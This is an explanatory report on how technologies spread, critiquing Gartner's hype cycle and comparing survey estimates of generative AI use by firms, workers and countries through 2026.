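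Supersonic passenger flight had a much lower ceiling. Airlines took options on more than 70 Concordes, but only 14 entered service. They carried about 2.5 million passengers in 27 years, or roughly one airline passenger in ten thousand. Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet, so tickets were expensive. Because of its sonic boom, the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, so Concorde flew mostly ocean routes. Cost and noise regulation limited its use, and either could change. A US executive order in June 2025 told the regulator to repeal the ban, and several companies want to build new supersonic aircraft.

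3D printing has spread differently in homes and in industry. In the early 2010s, enthusiasts predicted a printer in every home. Manufacturers now sell roughly four million low-cost printers a year, but the world has more than two billion households, and many of the buyers are hobbyists, schools and small workshops. Few people often need a one-off plastic part, and buying a mass-produced object is usually cheaper and easier than printing one.

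Industrial 3D printing is small too, with worldwide revenue of about $15 billion in 2024, around a thousandth of the value that manufacturing adds to the world economy. But a few trades depend on it. Manufacturers print nearly all custom hearing-aid shells, because each has to fit one ear, and makers of clear dental aligners print a different mould for each stage of a patient's treatment. Printing a thousand different objects costs little more than printing a thousand identical ones, but identical objects are far cheaper to make with a conventional mould. The size of the market for one-of-a-kind objects therefore limits how far industrial 3D printing can spread, and better printers will raise that limit only slowly unless they also become much cheaper to run.

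### From famous technologies to AI

Forecasters who apply this record to AI have to choose which technologies to compare it with, and that choice matters more than the choice of country. In WIPO's data, differences between technologies alone account for about 58 percent of the variation in adoption lags, and differences between countries for about 28 percent. Chatbots, unlike the telegraph, run on networks that already existed. WIPO notes that people in virtually every country had tried ChatGPT within days of its release in November 2022. A forecast of chatbot access based on the average lag of 41 years would have been far too slow.

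A forecaster who corrects for this can easily overshoot. Existing networks help a service reach people quickly but don't make it more useful to them, so a rapid start is weak evidence of high eventual adoption and weaker evidence of deep use. The correction also doesn't apply to driverless cars and household robots, which cannot rely on existing networks alone. Electric vehicles, which had a 37-year lag and need charging stations, are probably a better comparison for them than mobile networks.

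The 37 years depends on WIPO's choice to count from a General Motors prototype of 1973, although electric cars were on American streets around 1900. AI has the same problem. It spread around the world in days counting from ChatGPT, but took more than half a century counting from the first neural networks of the 1950s. Neither starting date is wrong, but they would lead to very different forecasts of how fast the next capability will spread.

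The lag also measures only the time until a technology arrives in a country, however few people have it. Electricity's average lag was 49 years. In the mid-1930s, more than fifty years after Thomas Edison opened the first power stations, only about one American farm in ten had electric service, and in 2023 more than 600 million people in the world still had no electricity. A forecaster who treats the lag as the time until a technology is common will expect widespread use decades too early. This mistake is especially easy to make with AI, because the lag to first use is close to zero.

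The datasets also consist almost entirely of successes. Comin and Mestieri started with 104 technologies and kept the 25 that had broad data for both rich and poor countries and records of the early years of diffusion. They assumed that these were representative of everything invented in the period. This is reasonable for a study of why incomes diverged, since the technologies that mattered most to incomes were likely to be among the 25. But a technology that stayed in a few countries or trades had little chance of getting into the sample. WIPO likewise chose technologies that rich and poor economies had adopted widely, and its 31 do not include nuclear power, supersonic flight or 3D printing.

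This selection makes forecasts of AI's ceiling too high. If 100 technologies look promising at the start and 30 become common, a historian who studies only those 30 can learn how long they took to spread, but will find a success rate of 100 percent. Estimates of speed are probably too high as well, because a technology that spreads very slowly is more likely to disappear from view before anyone collects data on it. To learn how often promising technologies fail, a researcher would need a list made before the outcomes were known.

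## Does the hype cycle predict which technologies become common?

Since 1995, the American research firm Gartner has published yearly charts showing where its analysts think promising technologies stand on a curve they call the hype cycle. The curve rises to a peak of excitement, drops into disappointment and then climbs to a steady level as the technology proves useful. People who went back to the old charts found that most technologies did not follow the curve, although commentators often treat it as a forecast that a technology in the dip will recover. Even technologies that do follow it may end up with few users, because the curve does not measure use.

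### How the hype cycle works

*Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) divides a technology's early life into five stages. A "technology trigger", such as a breakthrough or a public demonstration, gets people talking, usually when only laboratory prototypes exist. Press coverage and start-ups multiply until the technology reaches the "peak of inflated expectations". The first products then disappoint, the press turns negative, and the technology slides into the "trough of disillusionment", where some suppliers fail and others merge. On the "slope of enlightenment", firms that keep experimenting gradually learn what the technology is good for. At the "plateau of productivity", mainstream firms begin to buy it.

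In 2003 Gartner labelled the chart's vertical axis "visibility". On the page for its 2025 AI chart, Gartner says the axis measures expectations. Neither measures use, and most of the curve covers the period before a technology is widely used. Linden and Fenn wrote that hype peaks when almost nobody has adopted the technology, and that adoption is often well below 5 percent of the potential market when the "Slope of Enlightenment" begins.

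Gartner's analysts place each technology by consensus. According to Linden and Fenn, they rely mainly on the amount of hype in the early stages and give more weight to maturity and adoption later. They also use a different scale for each technology, so the heights of two points can't be compared. Jackie Fenn, who devised the model, later described it as "really an observation" about how people react to new technology (Marketoonist, *metaverse hype cycle*, 2022). The curve isn't based on an equation, unlike the S-curves that forecasters fit to adoption data.

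### Why the curve cannot separate wide use from a niche

A technology can complete the whole hype cycle and remain a niche product. Linden and Fenn write that the final height of the plateau depends on whether the technology is broadly applicable or benefits only a small market. Since analysts place a technology on the chart years before it reaches the plateau, its position doesn't indicate how high that plateau will be.

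Gartner's threshold for the plateau has the same limitation, because it is a share of a target audience that can be tiny. In 2003 a technology entered the plateau when about 30 percent of its target audience had adopted it or was doing so. By the time of Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024*, the figure was about 20 percent. The 2024 chart includes "sovereign AI", meaning governments' efforts to build and run their own AI. Gartner put its adoption at 20 to 50 percent of the target audience, or perhaps 40 to 100 governments.

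The 2024 chart also shows that a technology's position on the curve is loosely connected to how widely it is used. The table gives Gartner's estimates for six of the chart's entries, in the order they appear along the curve.

| Technology | Position in June 2024 | Share of target audience using it |
|---|---|---|
| First-principles AI (models that build in physical laws) | Rising towards the peak | 5–20% |
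| AI engineering (methods for running AI at scale) | At the peak | 1–5% |
| Generative AI | Just past the peak | 20–50% |
| Smart robots | Sliding into the trough | 1–5% |
| Knowledge graphs (structured databases of facts) | Climbing the slope | 5–20% |
| Computer vision | Entering the plateau | 20–50% |

Generative AI had already passed the adoption threshold for the plateau when Gartner placed it near the peak of the hype cycle. First-principles AI, which Gartner placed near the start, had reached as large a share of its target audience as knowledge graphs, which Gartner placed most of the way through the cycle.

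Linden and Fenn also allow many exceptions. "Fast-track" technologies, such as text messaging, skip the peak and trough. "Phoenix" technologies cycle repeatedly between enthusiasm and disillusionment. "Ghost" technologies work but attract too few buyers. Others become obsolete, are absorbed into other products or shrink to a niche. These exceptions make almost any history compatible with the model, so the only claim researchers can really test is that most technologies follow the main path. However, the 2003 report calls the curve an educational tool and recommends other methods for choosing between technologies.

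### What became of the technologies on old charts

Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's own technology databases for the peak, fall and recovery in expectations that the model predicts. They found inconsistencies in Gartner's reports and suggested that researchers look for hype within ordinary life-cycle models, without necessarily keeping the hype cycle. Checking Gartner against its own records can show that its placements of technologies on the cycle are inconsistent, but not how many people used a technology.

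The investor Michael Mullany took the simpler approach of rereading the old charts. His *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) starts with the first one, from 1995. Object-oriented programming had since become so common that nobody remarked on it, "emergent computing" had disappeared, and speech recognition had taken decades longer than expected. According to a summary in a 2020 blog post, *Worth Reading*, many other entries died, while some made progress when nobody was paying attention. Major technologies also went unnoticed even as they were becoming mainstream.

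Mullany examined every emerging-technologies chart from 2000 to 2016 and came to believe that the median technology does not follow the cycle. Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation* quotes Mullany's explanation for the model's popularity, which is that people remember the early excitement about technologies they use now and conclude that this is how technologies succeed. The technologies that vanished are much harder to remember.

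In *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), The Economist extended Mullany's work by tracing technologies through Gartner's charts and adding its own calculations. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go from innovation to excitement to despondency to wide adoption, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough do not rise again.

Together, the two estimates imply that at least half of the technologies fell into the trough, since only 40 percent of those that do so recover and a fifth of all the technologies complete the cycle. The others either spread without a slump or faded without a recognisable one. On these figures, a technology known only to be in the trough has about a 40 percent chance of recovery, while the shape of the curve suggests that recovery is nearly certain.

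### How far to trust the tests

The 40 percent is a rough number because Mullany and The Economist both worked from lists of technologies that Gartner chose. Gartner (2025) says it profiles about 2,000 technologies and frameworks each year and condenses them into a short "must-know" list for its emerging-technologies chart. Technologies that attract attention are probably overrepresented, so the full cycle may be even rarer among technologies in general.

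A technology can also leave the chart without failing. Gartner dropped three entries from its 2024 AI chart. It merged one into another entry, moved another to a different chart, and removed "AI maker and teaching kits" for a lack of hype, which doesn't necessarily mean the technology failed. Counting every missing entry as a failed technology would therefore have given three failures when there was at most one.

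Some technologies that seem to have failed only need more time. In 2003 Linden and Fenn gave video on demand as an example of a ghost technology, one that worked but had too little support from users or businesses. Netflix began streaming films in 2007. A researcher who stopped collecting data in 2005 would have counted video on demand as a failure, and some technologies that The Economist found in the trough in 2024 may yet recover. Counting technologies as failures too early makes the estimated failure rate too high.

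Judging success is also partly subjective. The Economist cites cloud computing as a technology that rose in "a pretty straight line", without euphoria or a bust, yet Gartner placed it at the peak of inflated expectations in 2009. The article also lists home 3D printers among the technologies that have not come back. That is reasonable for homes, but hearing-aid makers depend on 3D printing. If the only categories are recovery and failure, a technology with a few devoted users could count as either. The AI researcher and business professor Ethan Mollick told The Economist that it is hard to say much definitively because the data are "vibe-based".

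These problems could mean the true recovery rate is much higher or lower than estimated. But the hype cycle would reliably predict wide use only if nearly all technologies in the trough recovered and then spread widely, and none of the tests found anything close to that.

### Why expectations overshoot

Hype is real even if it doesn't follow a standard curve. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (Van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) found that patterns of hype varied a lot between internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity. The study measured hype by counting New York Times articles, according to a later review. Coverage of gene therapy took twenty years to peak, and its second peak was more than 20 percent higher than its first. The paper concludes that a field's ability to survive disappointment depends on how expectations at different levels interact. For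 example, people may still believe in a field after a particular project has failed.

The later review, *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* (Shi and Herniman, 2023), tries to repair the hype cycle model by giving it a mechanism. It distinguishes emotional expectations, which are vague and exciting, from logical ones, which are specific enough to check. Emotional expectations spread quickly, and people abandon them quickly. Logical expectations build up slowly because someone first has to make a product and learn what it does. Emotional expectations therefore dominate early on, and total expectations rise sharply. As evidence arrives, people drop the claims that don't fit it, and the total falls before logical expectations have grown enough to replace them.

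Their account explains why a dip could occur, and why most of it comes before the S-curve of adoption has properly started. The evidence for it is thin. Shi and Herniman interviewed experts about impact investing, which channels money towards solving social problems, and coded the events the experts recalled from 2005 to 2018. Emotional expectations peaked around 2009, while logical ones rose steadily. The study covers only one case, a financial practice rather than a technology, and relies on people's memories, which Mullany thinks are why the hype cycle looks so convincing.

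*Modeling Hype* (2026) describes a simulation in which the same pattern arises from feedback. Expectations follow a technology's perceived performance, but the media and other people's enthusiasm amplify them. Once expectations overshoot, disappointment temporarily slows adoption. Use of the technology still pays for further development, so it improves and adoption picks up again. The depth and timing of the slump depend on how strongly the media respond, how long people take to adjust their expectations, and how fast developers learn.

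The simulations are preliminary, and the researchers have not yet fitted them to industry data, so they show only that feedback can produce a hype cycle. They do suggest that forecasters should check whether a disappointing technology is still improving, because improving capability drives recovery in the model. A technology that has stopped improving, or whose cost is not falling, has much less reason to recover, even if its decline looks like part of a typical hype cycle.

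### AI's earlier winters

Artificial intelligence went through several rounds of hype and despair long before ChatGPT. The Economist describes excitement in the 1960s over programs such as ELIZA, an early chatbot, followed by "AI winters" in the 1970s and 1990s, when funding and academic interest fell. The British government, for instance, cut support for AI research after a critical 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill.

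Companies bought AI systems enthusiastically in the 1980s, especially expert systems, which stored a specialist's knowledge as a set of rules. Linden and Fenn wrote in 2003 that these and other AI techniques of the period had shrunk to niche applications, and they called AI a phoenix technology. They also observed that machine learning had merged with statistical methods to become data mining, so at least one part of AI kept spreading under a different name while the field was out of fashion.

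The AI winters suggest that the hype cycle is a poor guide to timing. Gartner says that technologies often take three to five years to move through it, but AI took more than half a century to get from ELIZA to a product with a mass audience. The winters also suggest that low interest is weak evidence about a technology's future. According to The Economist, research interest in AI was still declining as late as 2020, two years before ChatGPT.

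There could be another AI winter, in which investors and governments lose interest. In the 1970s, a funding cut mostly affected laboratories because few people outside them used AI. Today, however, hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, and many would probably continue even if investment fell sharply, as long as the companies could afford to run the models.

### Generative AI on the curve

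Gartner put generative AI at the peak of its hype cycle in 2023 and just past it in June 2024, according to Pragmatic Coders' *We analyzed 4 years of Gartner's AI hype*. By August 2025 generative AI was in the trough, and only 43 percent of organisations said their data were ready for AI (BigDATAwire, 2025). Gartner's summary of its 2025 AI chart described "steady investment in and adoption of AI".

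Journalists had announced a slump earlier. *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal* (Goldman, 2024) appeared during a fall in technology shares in August 2024. A month later, an article from the University of South Australia (2024) said that generative AI was following Gartner's curve, citing cancelled projects such as McDonald's attempt to automate drive-through orders. The Economist noted that 5.1 percent of American firms were using AI to produce goods and services, down from 5.4 percent earlier in the year.

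Use appears to have kept growing after that. The share of American firms using AI in the same official survey had passed 9 percent by the summer of 2025. OpenAI reported about 200 million weekly users of ChatGPT in August 2024, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion users in all in September 2026. Use grew fastest in absolute terms during the period when Gartner and much of the press thought the technology was heading into the trough or already there.

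The disappointment was mostly about companies' returns on AI. The Economist's *Welcome to the AI trough of disillusionment* describes the bosses of large firms as frustrated that their spending had not paid off. Later evidence supports them. According to IBM figures cited on the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026), only 25 percent of AI projects delivered the return that executives expected, and 16 percent reached the whole company. A Gartner survey found that 22 percent of organisations had scaled AI across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach. Many firms used AI without getting much out of it, so use could grow despite executives' complaints.

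Generative AI also fit the hype cycle poorly from the start. Linden and Fenn's signs of a fast-track technology are high value, ease of use, several strong suppliers, reliance on existing infrastructure and a quick move from consumers to companies. ChatGPT and its rivals showed at least the last four. Such technologies are supposed to spread quietly and skip the peak and trough, but generative AI spread just as fast with enormous fanfare. The estimate that six in ten technologies never leave the trough is based largely on technologies that most people had never used, so it probably understates generative AI's chances.

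By 2026 Gartner had moved parts of generative AI forward. In May, Digital Today, citing The Register, reported that Gartner had put none of the 30 technologies on its generative AI chart on the plateau, but that applications such as coding assistants and summarising tools were climbing the slope. In July, Gartner's *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* predicted that assistants and applications would soon reach the plateau. More than a billion people use these assistants, so their placement can only be a judgement about how well they serve businesses.

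AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, are now at the peak of the hype cycle. Huxiu reports that Gartner placed them there in April 2026, when a survey found that 17 percent of organisations had deployed them. Gartner (2026) adds that more than 60 percent expect to do so within two years, and predicts that organisations will cancel more than 40 percent of agent projects by the end of 2027. Use of agents could grow even while news of those cancellations looked like a trough. If only half of the organisations planning to deploy agents did so, and two in five of all users then gave up, the share of organisations using agents would still rise from 17 to about 28 percent.

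### Share prices, headlines and use

Commentators often take a fall in AI shares as evidence that AI is in the trough. *The deflating AI bubble is inevitable and healthy*, a 2024 opinion piece, said that a 20 percent fall in the chipmaker Nvidia's shares in July and August matched Gartner's chart, but the shares had reached a new high by November.

A share price reflects the profits that investors expect in future years, so it can fall while a company's sales are growing. If investors value a firm at 25 times next year's profit and cut their forecast of that profit from $10 billion to $8 billion, the firm's value drops from $250 billion to $200 billion. This can happen even if the firm has more customers than ever and its profit is still expected to grow from $6 billion this year. Prices also respond to interest rates and to how much of a company's growth depends on debt. Nvidia's price is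 a particularly indirect measure of chatbot use, because it depends on how many chips AI developers will order, which can change long before the number of users does.

Journalists write about what is new, so press coverage of a technology may fall because the technology has failed or because it has become ordinary. Linden and Fenn noted that hype typically disappears once a technology has millions of users, leaving only a few specialist magazines to cover it. A drop in articles about AI would therefore not show whether AI had failed or become ordinary.

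Past crashes show that a technology can keep spreading after its share prices collapse. The Economist describes how British railway companies, after their shares collapsed in the nineteenth century, used the money they had raised to build lines across the country. In 2000 the market crashed and 135 large internet companies failed, but the number of people online kept rising every year. A crash can still reduce use later by cutting developers' funding or forcing them to raise prices, though in these two cases the infrastructure was already paid for.

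The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 is a current example. In September, Kitson (2026) reported that Gartner expected global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026, to $2.7 trillion. Over October and November, an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value, according to the financial site 24/7 Wall St. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. None of these sources reported that people had stopped using AI.

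Usage figures from around that time were mostly strong. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion users just before share prices fell, and Huxiu reported that Anthropic's revenue had grown by more than 40 percent from the second quarter to the third. But most of these numbers predate the worst of the sell-off. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. This could mean that fewer people were signing up, that prices had fallen, or that customers had moved to rivals. Only the first would suggest that AI use was levelling off, and share prices cannot show which it was.

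## How many people and firms use AI in 2026?

By mid-2026, about three in five working-age Americans used generative AI and a little under half of American workers used it for their jobs, but fewer than a quarter of American firms said they used AI. Worldwide, AI has more than a billion users. Three well-run US surveys in late 2025 put AI adoption at 18, 41 and 78 percent. The estimates differ mostly because the surveys asked different groups and counted different things as use.

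### American adults and workers

The Real-Time Population Survey has asked a nationally representative sample of Americans aged 18 to 64 about generative AI since August 2024. The share who use it rose from 45 percent that month to 62 percent in May 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). Use at work grew more slowly, from 33 to 45 percent of workers.

These are probably the best figures for how many Americans use generative AI. But the sample stops at age 64, and older people tend to use AI less, so the rate for all adults is probably lower. The results also fluctuate from quarter to quarter. Figures in a Federal Reserve note, Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), imply that use at work was about 31 percent in November 2024, two points lower than three months earlier. A year later it was 41 percent, so a small drop in one quarter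 is weak evidence that a trend has turned.

### Three answers for late 2025

Allen compares the Real-Time Population Survey with two business surveys. The Census Bureau contacts 200,000 of the 1.2 million firms in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey every two weeks. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta questions senior executives for its Survey of Business Uncertainty.

| Survey | Date | What the percentage counts | Result |
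|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | December 2025 | Firms that use AI, each firm counted equally | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | November 2025 | Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | November 2025 | Firms that use AI, weighted by number of employees | 78% |

All three figures could be correct for the same economy. For example, an economy might have 100 firms, 95 with five employees each and five with 280 each. If all five large firms and 13 of the small ones adopt AI, 18 percent of firms have adopted it, but they employ 1,465 of the 1,875 workers, or 78 percent. If just over half of their employees use AI themselves, 41 percent of all workers do.

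Workers in the real American economy are similarly concentrated in a few large firms. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of firms but employ 27 percent of workers, while the 0.9 percent of firms with 250 or more employees employ 56 percent. Allen therefore recommends the Census survey for the share of businesses that have adopted AI and the Real-Time Population Survey for the share of workers who use it. The Atlanta survey gives a good upper bound on how many workers have access to AI tools through their employer.

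Allen cites an earlier review of 16 surveys whose estimates of AI use at work in mid-2024 ranged from about 5 to 40 percent.

### Large and small firms

On October 22, 2026, the Census Bureau published its last figures before the question changed again. The programmer Simon Willison averaged the six latest surveys for each firm size (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*).

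| Employees | Firms that used AI in the past two weeks |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

Large firms are about twice as likely to use AI as small ones, but the smallest firms are slightly more likely to use it than those with five to nineteen employees. Allen notes that young firms, which tend to be small, are active users, and that the number of new AI-related businesses jumped in 2023.

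Weighting explains only part of the gap between 18 and 78 percent. Weighting Willison's rates by the number of firms in each size group gives about 23 percent, and weighting them by the number of employees gives about 34 percent. Even if every firm with 250 or more employees had answered yes, the employee-weighted figure would be only about 68 percent. Allen thinks the surveys disagree mainly because they differ in sampling and in the unit counted, but those differences cannot be the only reason.

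Some of the rest must come from the questions and the people answering them. The Census Bureau originally designed its question to capture significant use, and respondents may still understand it that way. About a tenth of them say they do not know whether their firm uses AI, but executives may feel pressure to say that theirs does.

Nationally, 45 percent of workers use a chatbot for work. Even a 2 percent rate would mean five users at a firm with 250 employees, so nearly every large firm must have employees who use AI. Yet only 41 percent of large firms told the Census Bureau that they used it. Most of the people who answered for the other firms were probably describing official use or didn't know what their colleagues were doing.

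### Two changes to the Census question

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about use "in any of its business functions". A furniture maker whose marketing team drafted advertisements with a chatbot could reasonably have answered no to the first question and yes to the second.

Reported use rose immediately after the question changed. Adoption had grown by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September 2025, to just under 10 percent, and by the end of December it was 18 percent. A chart joining the two series would show adoption almost doubling in three months, but most of that increase came from the new question.

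Multiplying the old figures by a single factor would not correct for the change, because the factor differs between industries. Allen found that reported use rose by 47 percent in professional services, which include law and consulting, from about 23 to 33 percent of firms. In manufacturing it rose by 159 percent, from about 5 to 12 percent. The government shutdown of autumn 2025 fell between the two series, so some of each jump may be real growth that happened while the Census Bureau was not collecting data.

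The Census Bureau changed the question again on October 19, 2026. Following a presidential order, it now asks whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI", and explains that this is what it formerly called artificial intelligence. It also gives new examples, including coding, marketing and customer service. The new name could confuse some respondents into answering no, while the examples could remind others of uses they had forgotten. Because both changed at once, a jump or drop in the first results, which were due on November 5, would be hard to interpret.

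### The dip of 2025

In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". Based on the Census data, averaged over six surveys, it showed AI use among firms with 250 or more employees falling from about 14 percent in July to 12 percent in August. Corporate adoption appeared to be slowing.

The dip was about as large as chance alone could plausibly produce. At the end of 2025, each survey drew about 20,000 responses, but only about 440 came from firms that large. A sample of 440 has a margin of error of about three percentage points at that level of adoption, and averaging six surveys reduces it to a little over one point. The dip could have been real, but it was too small to support a forecast.

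Under the broader question, use among large firms rose from about 30 percent in February 2026 to 40.7 percent in October, so the earlier dip did not mean that large companies were giving up on AI. The rise doesn't prove the dip was noise, because the Census Bureau had stopped asking the old question. Large firms might have paused in using AI to produce goods and services while their office staff took it up. Even during the dip, individual workers' use of AI at work was growing, and in the three months to November 2025 it grew at the fastest rate the Real-Time Population Survey had recorded.

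Payment records don't depend on how a survey question is worded. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, counts how many of its customers pay AI companies. More than half did in September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Ramp's customers are probably keener on new technology than the average firm. But the count leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software, which should make it too low. It is still more than twice the Census rate, so the difference between Ramp's customers and other firms is probably large.

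Ramp's data are more useful for comparisons within the sample. They show bigger differences between industries than between firm sizes, with software and publishing far ahead of construction and restaurants. The share of firms paying OpenAI levelled off late in 2025, while the share paying Anthropic grew to become the largest. One developer's sales can therefore stall while AI use keeps spreading.

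### Britain and the rest of Europe

The share of British firms using at least one AI technology doubled between two government surveys that used similar methods. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, carried out the first with IFF Research between February and May 2025 and reported a share of 16 percent. The second consisted of 3,503 telephone interviews between January 7 and April 21, 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026). *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the share had reached 32 percent.

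In 2025 only 5 percent of British firms said they planned to adopt AI in the near future, and 80 percent were neither using it nor planning to. If the two samples are comparable, at least a tenth of all British firms went from having no plans to use AI to using it within about a year. American firms predicted their own behaviour better. Around 9 percent told the Census Bureau at the start of 2025 that they expected to use AI within six months, and about 9 percent were using it by the end of June.

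Official British surveys roughly agree, but others give much higher figures. The Office for National Statistics found that 35 percent of firms with ten or more employees use AI, up from 12 percent in 2023, according to The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* (2026). A British Chambers of Commerce survey found 54 percent, according to IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026). In November the software company Intuit said that 88 percent of the small British businesses it surveyed used AI regularly, according to Business Quarter's *British SMEs overtake US AI adoption* (2026).

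The official surveys try to represent all firms in a given size range. The Chambers of Commerce and Intuit have less reason to reach small firms that keep their accounts on paper. Their figures may be useful for tracking change, since the Chambers' earlier surveys found 23 percent in 2023, 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025, but they are poor estimates of the share of firms that use AI.

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI.

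Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20 percent of EU firms with at least ten employees used at least one of the AI technologies on its list in 2025, up from 13.5 percent a year earlier. National figures ranged from about 5 percent in Romania to 42 percent in Denmark, a much wider gap than that between large and small firms in America. About a third of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU used generative AI in 2025.

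Adoption rates in two countries can be compared reliably only when the same survey covers both. The British and American governments asked firms different questions, so Britain's 32 percent of firms in early 2026 can't be compared directly with America's 18 percent at the end of 2025. Research using comparable surveys of workers, cited by Britain's Office for National Statistics, found higher use in America. In early 2026, 43 percent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, against around 36 percent in Britain, which was one of the higher adopters in Europe.

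### Users counted by OpenAI and Google

OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, while Google's Gemini app had a billion monthly users. Someone who opens a chatbot once a month is counted in most monthly totals but in only about one weekly total in four, so OpenAI's lead is probably larger than the difference between the two figures.

The totals cannot be added together, since many people use both products. Both companies can also count accounts or devices more easily than people, so someone with a work account and a private one may be counted twice. But the totals leave out the very large number of people who use domestic chatbots in mainland China, where neither company offers its assistant. It is safe to say that AI assistants have more than a billion users worldwide, and the true number could be much higher.

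### Gaps between countries

Microsoft publishes the most widely used estimates of AI use by country. It uses anonymised data from its own software to estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft adjusts the raw data for device access and mobile phone use. The estimates cover 147 economies and correlate strongly with GDP.

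The table shows the three most recent editions. The first two rows come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), except for the worldwide figure for early 2026, which the Thai news service RYT9 (2026) reported. The last row comes from the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026). Microsoft calls richer countries the Global North and poorer ones the Global South.

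| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 |

The gap between North and South, which Microsoft describes as a widening divide, has grown in percentage points but hardly changed in relative terms. The rate in the North was 1.75 times the rate in the South in late 2025 and 1.78 times in the second quarter of 2026. When two groups are both early in an S-curve and grow at similar proportional rates, the one that is ahead gains more percentage points.

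The figures also imply that roughly two-thirds of AI users live in the Global South despite its lower rate of use, because the averages are consistent only if about four-fifths of the world's working-age people live there.

Differences between countries are much larger than the averages suggest. In the second quarter of 2026, AI use reached 73.3 percent in the United Arab Emirates and 64.3 percent in Singapore, but was 13.4 percent in Thailand. The United States ranked 21st, at 33.0 percent. The headline of MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) fits the country's ranking better than its AI use, which had risen from 28.3 percent in the second half of 2025.

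Microsoft's estimates are probably too low. Its American figure is about half of the 62 percent that the Real-Time Population Survey found in the same quarter for nearly the same age group. Its worldwide figure comes to roughly a billion people, fewer than the number of users OpenAI alone reported three months later. The survey may count some people who have tried AI only a few times, but Microsoft also has to infer most phone use from computer data. That inference is likely to be weakest in poorer countries, where many people go online only by phone, so the ranking of countries is more reliable near the top than near the bottom.

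The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a panel of experts from many countries, says more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but rates are probably still below 10 percent in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

Anthropic's index divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a country with 2 percent of the people and 6 percent of the use would score 3. In the September 2025 edition, Israel scored about 7, Singapore 4.6, the United States 3.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. The average working-age American therefore used Claude about 18 times as much as the average working-age Nigerian. That ratio is far larger than Microsoft's gap between North and South, partly because it compares two countries rather than two regions, and partly because it reflects how much people use Claude as well as how many use it. The index covers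 only Claude, which has fewer users than ChatGPT or Gemini.

### Gaps between languages

The effect of language on AI use is hard to separate from that of income, because many countries whose languages AI handles badly are also poor. In *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (2024), Yan Liu and He Wang of the World Bank found that middle-income countries accounted for more than half of web traffic to AI tools and low-income countries for less than 1 percent. Higher incomes and better English were both associated with greater use. The data end in March 2024, so they describe early users, who may have been unusually comfortable with English.

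A later study by Microsoft researchers, *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025), tried to isolate the effect of language on AI use. It used a regression to control for social and economic differences between countries. In countries whose main languages have little text for models to learn from, the share of people using AI was about 20 percent lower than those differences alone would predict (for example, 8 percent instead of 10). This effect is modest next to the gaps between rich and poor countries.

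AI use in South Korea rose as the models improved. OpenAI's older free model scored 16 on Korea's university entrance exam, GPT-4o scored 75, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 100. Microsoft estimates that AI use in the country rose from about 26 percent in the first half of 2025 to more than 30 percent in the second half and 40.6 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft attributes part of the increase to government policy and to a craze for cartoon-style images in April 2025, and data from one country isn't enough to tell whether policy, the craze or better models mattered most.

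### AI, the internet and the personal computer

Generative AI has spread faster among Americans than the personal computer or the internet had at the same age, according to Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, the economists behind the Real-Time Population Survey. About 55 percent of American adults under 65 used generative AI in August 2025, not quite three years after ChatGPT's release. Only about 20 percent used a personal computer three years after IBM launched its first in 1981, and about 30 percent used the internet three years after it opened fully to commercial traffic in 1995.

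Generative AI reached about half of American adults around two years faster than the internet, which took five years, from 1995 to 2000. Computers reached half of American households in about 2000, nearly two decades after IBM launched its PC.

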